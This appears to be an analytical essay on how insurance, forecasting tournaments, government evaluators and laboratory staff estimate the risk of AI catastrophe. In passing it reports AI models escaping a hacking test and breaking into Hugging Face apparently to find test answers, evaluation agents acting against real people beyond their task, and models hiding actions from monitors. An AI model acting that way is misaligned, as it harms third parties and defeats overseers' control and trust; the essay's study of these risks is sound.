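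Insurers already cover much AI risk without charging for it, because older policies don't mention AI. A report by AIUC and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimated that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is of this kind, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC sells new AI policies, and some people in the industry call such warnings a sales campaign, but the brokers at Lockton Re also found that general liability insurers don't model or price AI risks. The lack of an extra charge for AI cover therefore doesn't show that a company's AI is safe.

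### Whether refusing cover is information

Insurers usually have years of claims data when they stop covering houses on a floodplain, but they have very few claims involving AI. In a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's insurance market in London, most answers about AI were based on opinion instead of data. Claims so far range from 812 Canadian dollars, for wrong advice from an airline's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

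Sixty filings also reflect far fewer than sixty independent judgments. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that seven insurers made over 60% of the filings, and that the wording draws heavily on the ISO's. Many companies may be repeating one opinion, as with mortgage ratings before 2008. Some insurers may never use the exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. Insurers seem to worry more about lawsuits than about disasters, and most AI lawsuits so far concern matters like copyright, privacy and discrimination.

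Still, insurers are turning down willing customers. In a survey of corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Insurers would presumably sell that cover if they were confident that AI losses would be small and unrelated. Their reluctance is evidence against confident predictions of modest losses, but it doesn't show whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

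Investors paid record prices for Anthropic's shares in the same autumn. Investors and insurers could agree completely about the danger and still make opposite choices, because their possible gains and losses differ. Someone who buys $100 of shares can lose at most $100 and might make several times that, whereas an insurer that charges $2 for $100 of cover can make at most $2 and might lose $98.

The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect the problem to fade. They argued in May 2026 that insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies and that a specialized market will develop, as one did for hacking. They are probably right about ordinary harms, although the hacking market took about twenty years to mature. But more claims data won't help much with a catastrophe that would bankrupt every insurer.

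### What nuclear premiums revealed

Congress faced a similar problem in 1957, when private insurers wouldn't cover nuclear power stations at any price the operators could pay. It responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which now has three parts:

- Each operator buys private insurance, currently about $500 million per site.
- If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors share the excess, up to roughly $160 million per reactor.
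- The law caps total liability at the sum of these two layers, about $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider what to do about any damage above that.

Premiums for the private layer contain some information about small accidents and almost none about large ones. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that costs $500 million, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of one that costs $100 billion. A private insurer that covers only the first $500 million pays an average of $505,000 a year. If the large accident becomes ten times as likely, expected damage rises from $1.5 million to $10.5 million a year, but the insurer's average cost rises only to $550,000.

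Owners pay into the industry layer only after an accident, so it has no advance premium from which to infer the risk. But it gives every owner a reason to worry about careless operators elsewhere.

The government once sold nuclear plant operators coverage above their private insurance, and its prices revealed even less about risk. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that the fee was each plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number, so an operator could lower it by building a smaller plant but not by running the plant more safely.

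Allen doubts that the nuclear scheme would suit AI. The United States has only about a hundred reactors, at known sites and under a single regulator, whereas companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. This is a good objection to extending the scheme to every user of AI. It is a weaker objection to covering the few companies that develop the most powerful models, because those companies are about as easy to find as reactors.

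### Punitive damages for near misses

In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts make AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens. If an AI system caused a small harm of a kind that tends to accompany an uninsurable risk, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that risk. The victims of the small harm would be alive to sue, and the developer would still have money to pay the damages.

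Suppose a developer's carelessness creates a 10% chance each year that a model escapes from a test and does $10 million of damage, and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $50 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe accounts for $5 billion of expected harm a year, but a developer worth $1 trillion would expect to pay only $100 million of that, because it can't pay more than it is worth. Courts would have to award $49 billion in punitive damages for each escape to make up the missing $4.9 billion a year.

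In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the test answers. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for community defences and a full log of what the models had done. By early September, OpenAI hadn't agreed. The break-in did little lasting damage, so compensation for that damage alone would give developers little reason to prevent another.

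Trout raises four objections to Weil's proposal:

1. It would be a new use of punitive damages and might be unconstitutional.
2. Small harms that reliably go with uninsurable dangers may be hard to find.
3. Courts' estimates of the connection would be erratic.
4. Developers might spend the money on lawyers instead of safety.

The constitutional problem is serious because the award in the example is 4,900 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be acceptable. The award also depends heavily on the estimated chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 1 in a million, the right award falls from $49 billion to $490 million, and a jury would have no good way to choose between the two.

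One argument for Weil's method is that the present system treats the uninsurable part of the danger as zero, and even a poor estimate may be better. A trial could also produce knowledge that no market would, because courts can order a developer to hand over internal documents and make its engineers testify under oath. But a developer that faces a $49 billion penalty has a strong reason to hide its near misses. Laws like the one Illinois passed in July 2026, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, would help. Like betting on near misses, the method fails if a dangerous system behaves well until it can cause a catastrophe.

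### Compulsory insurance with the government behind it

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make AI developers buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Mandatory insurance would stop developers from relying on bankruptcy to avoid paying damages, at least up to the amount insured, and would give insurers a reason to inspect them. But insurers would still need someone else to cover the largest losses. Allen describes an industry proposal for about $500 million of private insurance and a pool in the low tens of billions, and he would add a layer of government coverage above both. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* likewise suggests that developers might insure one another.

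A $50 billion pool would cover only a thousandth of a $50 trillion catastrophe. If the government promised to cover the rest without charging for it, it would be subsidizing dangerous activity, and premiums would leave out taxpayers' losses, just as option prices left out the losses that investors expected bank bailouts to cover. The industry proposal warns that the American backstop for terrorism insurance works as a subsidy. The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe in advance. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a war exclusion applied to $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack, and settled in January 2024.

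Trout proposes charging developers for the government's protection. The fee for each training run would depend on how dangerous the run is, so it would in effect be a tax on danger. Because developers would pay in advance, the fee could discourage even a risk of extinction.

To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers' own. It would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which gives the highest rewards to answers that turn out to be more common than the participants predicted. Under certain assumptions, participants do best by answering honestly if most others do. Developers would still want to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. But a developer would then have a reason to exaggerate the danger, since this could raise its rivals' fees. Independent experts would have to outnumber the developers,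 and many of them know less than the developers do.

Trout's fee would give developers a market-style incentive, but it would be based on an estimate from a survey of experts. If the experts were wrong by a factor of a hundred, the fee would be too, and nobody could profit by correcting it.

Private insurers would need some way to check what developers tell them. Connecticut plans to license up to five independent organizations to verify AI systems from July 2027. Allen recommends such licensing in a paper sponsored by Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the approach. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, just as banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. Allen replies that these verifiers would need a public license and that bills in two states bar their staff from owning shares in their clients. Those rules should help, but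 a verifier that depends on a developer's fees still has a reason to please that developer.

### Catastrophe bonds for AI

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers sponsor catastrophe bonds that would pay out in a defined AI disaster. Investors put up the money at the start, so their ability to pay later is not in doubt. If two developers issued bonds with the same terms and one had to offer 8% extra interest while the other offered 4%, investors would probably consider the first about twice as likely to cause the disaster. Investors' dislike of losing money in a crisis would raise both rates, so it would mostly cancel out of the comparison. This is the most promising way to get a useful price from AI insurance.

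The main difficulty is deciding when the bonds should pay. A reader of AI Frontiers asks how a contract would define an AI that controls resources if the money is in a human's name. A simple trigger, such as a number of deaths that a court attributes to one model, would take years to settle. A faster trigger might not be met even if a disaster occurred. Triggers were a problem even for the pandemic bonds, where laboratories could test for the disease.

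The bonds would also be small. Investors would have to set aside $50 trillion to cover $50 trillion of damage, and the pandemic bonds raised only $320 million. Many investors already own AI shares, which would probably crash in the same disaster, so they would want a lot of extra interest. That interest, like an insurance premium, would include no compensation for the risk of extinction.

### Writing the disaster first

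All these schemes need someone to estimate the chance of events that have never happened, some of which nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method based on an exercise from terrorism insurance. The US Treasury asked insurers to calculate what they would owe if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium and 100 pounds of TNT exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with a light wind from the southwest.

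For AI, one group would write detailed stories of this kind, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate each story's likelihood and cost. An agency would combine these estimates with evidence from real events, publish the results and commission the next story. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and contaminates twenty New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 people. If underwriters put the yearly chance at 1 in 10,000 and the cost at $20 billion, the story adds $2 million to the expected annual loss, an amount that an estimate based only on past events would leave out.

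One objection is that underwriters have no data on such events either. If they can't tell a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance from a 1 in a million chance, they can't tell whether a hundred separate stories add up to a yearly risk of 1% or 0.01%. The Atlanta exercise does little to answer this objection, because insurers had to estimate only what the bomb would cost, which is much easier than estimating how likely it is. Vivid details may also make a story seem more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely.

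Carpenter and colleagues expect the detail to restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency. A story with five steps, each with a 1 in 5 chance of following from the last, has a 1 in 3,125 chance of reaching the end. Keeping the writers and underwriters apart should also stop the writers from vouching for their own stories. These are sensible precautions, but the underwriters needn't sell any insurance, so they lose no money if they are wrong. Publishing detailed plans for attacks would also be risky.

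The stories could be useful even if the probability estimates are poor. Unlike an insurance premium, the story about the subway attack shows readers which requests an AI model should refuse and which laboratory supplies to watch.

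## Forecasters, government evaluators and laboratory staff as rival sources of knowledge about AI risk

Every insurance scheme for AI catastrophes needs someone to estimate the danger, whether an underwriter, a jury or a panel of experts. Market prices seem to contain little knowledge about extinction, but other sources may have no more. Forecasters, government evaluators and laboratory staff all have some claim to know more than investors, and much the same questions apply to them as to a market: what they know, what they gain by revealing it, whether their answers are really probabilities, and how they find out when they are wrong.

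### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 169 participants: 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records on shorter-term questions, and 89 experts. Participants first made their own forecasts, then explained and revised them in teams. The institute offered prizes for persuasive explanations. It used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030 because the outcomes would be known too late to use for scoring.

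An AI catastrophe meant AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the human population to below 5,000. The table gives the median estimates of the superforecasters and the AI experts.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
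| Extinction from AI, experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Forecasters' probabilities have a big advantage over market prices because readers can take a forecast of 2% to mean 2%, without working out what a dollar would be worth after the disaster. Forecasters can also receive their prizes before any catastrophe occurs.

But the two groups' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of almost six. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of paid argument. The researchers suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that events will embarrass them. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones.

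There are also more ordinary explanations. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants describe losing motivation and waiting more than a week for replies. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The 12% also partly reflects who signed up. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

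Small changes in wording may matter even more. In the institute's survey of the public, people who gave their answers as odds ("1 in so many") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. An employee of the institute expects a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions. That is probably right, but even an effect 10,000 times smaller would change estimates by a factor of 100, far more than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

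In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. This is a sensible way to argue, but to move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would have to see evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Few events before 2030 could provide evidence that strong without killing people.

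### How the short-term forecasts turned out

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups underestimated AI progress in the four of those 38 that concerned AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
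| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were unrelated, but all four happened because AI improved quickly, so they are closer to a single surprise, worth perhaps 2 or 4 to 1. The experts were also too optimistic about other technologies. They thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilo in 2024, while the superforecasters said $4.50 and the actual figure was $7.50. Perhaps specialists expect rapid progress in whatever they study, and the AI specialists happened to be right.

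Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither did better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual, so the institute got the benefit that people hope to get from a market without any trading.

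Forecasters have kept underestimating AI since then. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters on how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median answers of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

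In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium ones by the end of 2027.

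Todd also lists what forecasters got right, including that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Forecasters did better in a survey about 2025 that the research group Epoch AI reviewed. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Forecasts for computer use and programming were also fairly close. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Respondents were looking only about a year ahead, so forecasters can probably predict AI progress over short periods but not when it speeds up.

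### Whether good forecasts of progress say anything about extinction

In the tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so they give little support to the idea that the people who were right about progress are also right about the danger.

AI progress affects the risk, but most of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, and benchmark scores have little bearing on that. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can replace human workers cheaply, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Under that assumption, the experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', compared with nine times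 before.

Company leaders had the best record in Todd's comparison. They had seen unreleased models and decided how much computing power to buy, so they were partly predicting their own plans. This knowledge of particular circumstances is valuable, but it gives them no special insight into whether a superintelligent system would kill people. The fact that Anthropic's leaders foresaw rapid progress is therefore little reason to give more weight to Amodei's risk estimate of up to 25%.

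The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a new panel's estimates from May and June 2026, using the 2022 definition of a catastrophe. It describes a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a fast one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario, 10% in the fast one, and 5% without assuming either. The 5% estimate is well below the 12% of 2022, but the panels were different, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

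The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun collecting forecasts from AI models, since one matched superforecasters on its standard test in July 2026. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median forecast of four leading models as 12.3% by 2100. Models can be queried repeatedly at little cost, but a dangerous model would have an incentive to give a low figure. Models also have no more past catastrophes to learn from than people do, and they were trained on many of the same texts that people read.

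Published estimates vary largely because they answer different questions. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that experts considered 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes if nobody acts to reduce them over the next five years. But a catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. A threshold of a tenth of humanity would require more than 800 million deaths. The Queensland estimates are also hard to combine. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of one or more catastrophes would be at least 85%, so the experts must have either thought that the risks overlapped a great deal or not calculated the combined probability.

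Forecasters are more useful on smaller disasters. The 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the superforecasters said 70%. If such events occur, forecasters can learn how well they judged them and improve.

### Breaking into Zero Energy

Government evaluators, unlike forecasters, can run the AI system and watch what it does. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests how well models can attack computer networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

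The institute then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The conditions favoured the models, because their cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, this was a big advance in eight months. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that the testers had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

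The finding depended on access that investors didn't have. An ordinary customer can't switch off a model's safeguards, and few people have a realistic company network that they are allowed to attack. It is hard to think of a market price that could have revealed it. Cyber insurance premiums reflect past claims, and a developer's share price might even rise on news that its model is very good at hacking. An exchange could have listed a contract on whether an AI would break into Zero Energy by the end of 2026, and OpenAI's staff might have made its price accurate if they could trade. But someone would still have had to build the network and run the models to settle the contract, and the people who built the network would apparently have bet on the wrong outcome.

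Evaluators who watch a break-in during a test can tell defenders how the attackers got in, which is much more useful than knowing that a market price has doubled. But the test doesn't measure the probability of a catastrophe. Real companies have security staff who may notice an attack, and breaking into one network is many steps away from killing a tenth of humanity.

### Why Hayek's followers would distrust the evaluators

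Hayek conceded that experts may be better at using scientific knowledge, but a government evaluator who examines a system for a few weeks lacks much of what its developers know. Developers see how a model behaves on thousands of ordinary tasks, which shortcuts it takes, and which problems disappeared for reasons nobody understood. Evaluators mostly find what they thought to test for. They also have to reduce a model's behaviour to comparable results, and Hayek complained that statistics leave out the details on which decisions depend.

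Politics affects what officials look for. In February 2025 British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Even if that choice was right, a minister who wants investment from AI companies could just as easily steer the institute away from a more important danger. Investors can bet on a danger they think is real without a minister's approval.

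Evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. The AI Security Institute needed OpenAI's cooperation to test models without safeguards. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers only OpenAI's models, and the institute says it expects to test other laboratories' models on the network in future. Unless the law guarantees access, a company that dislikes a report can cooperate less next time, and evaluators know this when they write.

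Finally, a government can impose one mistake on everyone. A trader who overestimates a danger loses her own money. But on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If officials had misjudged the danger, every foreign user lost access because of their mistake, and nobody could profit by proving them wrong. Officials can just as easily underestimate a danger, as bank regulators did with AAA mortgage securities before 2008.

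The critics can also point to a case in which an evaluator, whose purpose is to find dangers, created one. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that its AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber test, well beyond their task. The institute had given them internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, and that by the start of October it could resume most of its work. Because the institute published its mistake, other organizations that run such tests can learn from it.

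These objections are strong against a single authority that decides which models anyone may build, but much weaker against a body that tests models and publishes its findings, since readers can draw their own conclusions and other evaluators can check the work. Having several evaluators also reduces the risk of one big mistake. If each has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability and their errors are unrelated, the chance that three all miss it is less than 1%. But if each also has a 20% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe model, there is a 49% chance that at least one of the three will do so. A rule that lets any evaluator block a release would therefore stop many harmless models. Three evaluators are also little better than one if they all use the same tests.

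### What laboratory staff know and can't trade on

Laboratory staff have local knowledge that officials lack, and some of it emerged in public disputes in the autumn of 2026. One case was Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September, which investors mostly ignored. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

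On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (October 2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and of breaking its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this. Korbak says the company objected to the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI denies that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

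Outsiders can't tell who is right, but on either account other employees have learned that they can be fired for sharing information in the wrong way. The three researchers say they fear that the company's messages about the firings have discouraged open disagreement. If so, fewer warnings from OpenAI in future wouldn't mean that its staff are less worried.

Staff also have a financial reason not to disclose risks. Suppose an engineer owns $5 million of her employer's shares and knows of a fault that would lower their price by 10% if it became public. Revealing it would cost her $500,000, even if she kept her job. Suppose that revealing it would also cut the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000. That would save an expected 820,000 other lives, but if she values her own life at $10 million, the reduction is worth only $1,000 to her, so a purely selfish engineer would keep quiet. She couldn't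 profit by betting against the company either, because insider dealing law and most employment contracts forbid it.

Some laboratory employees are willing to lose money to speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it. Such people are worth listening to because of what they are willing to give up, but they are also likely to be the most worried people in the company. If five employees out of thousands resign with warnings, their colleagues may be calm, or they may be just as frightened but waiting for their shares to vest.

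The facts that laboratory staff reveal also matter more than how frightened they are. If an engineer says that a model hid its actions from a monitor in a particular test, others can check the claim. An estimate that the chance of extinction is 10% is an opinion, and the engineer has no more experience of such events than anyone else.

### Publishing, outside testing and protected disclosure

Each of these channels passes on scattered knowledge without using prices. Publishing takes the fewest resources. Kokotajlo later helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario described, and Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts. This is some evidence that a former employee can pass on useful knowledge without trading on it, though one success could be luck. Readers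 can also criticize a published argument step by step. But a company decides what its current staff may publish and can leave out whatever would embarrass it. It may also have good reasons for secrecy, such as to avoid publishing working instructions for a cyberattack.

Outside evaluators can ask for information a company wouldn't have volunteered, and their findings can change informed opinion quickly. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought their forecasts forward in response. They now all think that AI able to replace a laboratory's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, whereas Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of it before 2029. Dispersed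 knowledge is supposed to spread this way, but people can also copy one error this way without any government forcing them to. METR's estimate is uncertain enough that it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

Protected disclosure lets staff report a danger to someone outside their chain of command without losing their jobs. It is the only one of these channels that works when the company wants to keep the information secret. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks at the largest developers. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to responsible people inside the company. This wording suits facts about particular systems much better than general fears of extinction. But the law doesn't cover reports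 to a private evaluator like METR, which were the subject of Korbak's dispute with OpenAI.

Disclosure can even pay, because the US securities regulator gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. An employee who proved that a company had lied to investors about its safety tests might earn millions, whereas trading on the same knowledge could send her to prison. But the regulator pays only if the company broke securities law, and a company can build something very dangerous while describing it accurately to investors.

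Someone still has to understand the report and act on it. The Thiokol engineers' warning reached NASA the night before the Challenger launch but never reached the officials who made the final decision. A regulator that receives hundreds of reports and employs few people who can judge them might do no better. Letting staff speak directly to evaluators would help, because the evaluators could then test the model to check the complaint.

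### From facts about a system to a chance of extinction

Nobody has shown that they can estimate the probability of human extinction, and no track record could show it. People can only test parts of the argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the danger down in this way, and Hadshar lists the probabilities he gave for events by 2070:

- Companies can build AI systems that plan and act strategically, at a cost they can afford (65%).
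- They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
- It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power than systems that do but look attractive to use anyway (40%).
- Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).

Each figure is conditional on the earlier statements being true, so multiplying them gives a 13.5% chance of such damage. Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe, which implies about a 37% chance that the damage, if it occurred, would grow into one.

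Investors, evaluators and laboratory staff can all help assess the first two statements, which events since then have largely confirmed. If both are now certain and nothing else changes, the chance of an existential catastrophe rises from 5% to nearly 10%. Evaluators and staff can also find evidence about the third, for example by checking whether models conceal their actions. Incident reports are relevant to the fourth.

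No test can measure the chance that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to a permanent loss of human control. If that chance is 3.7% instead of 37%, the final estimate falls from nearly 10% to about 1%. Changing this one guess moves the estimate by more than the gap between the superforecasters and the experts in 2022.
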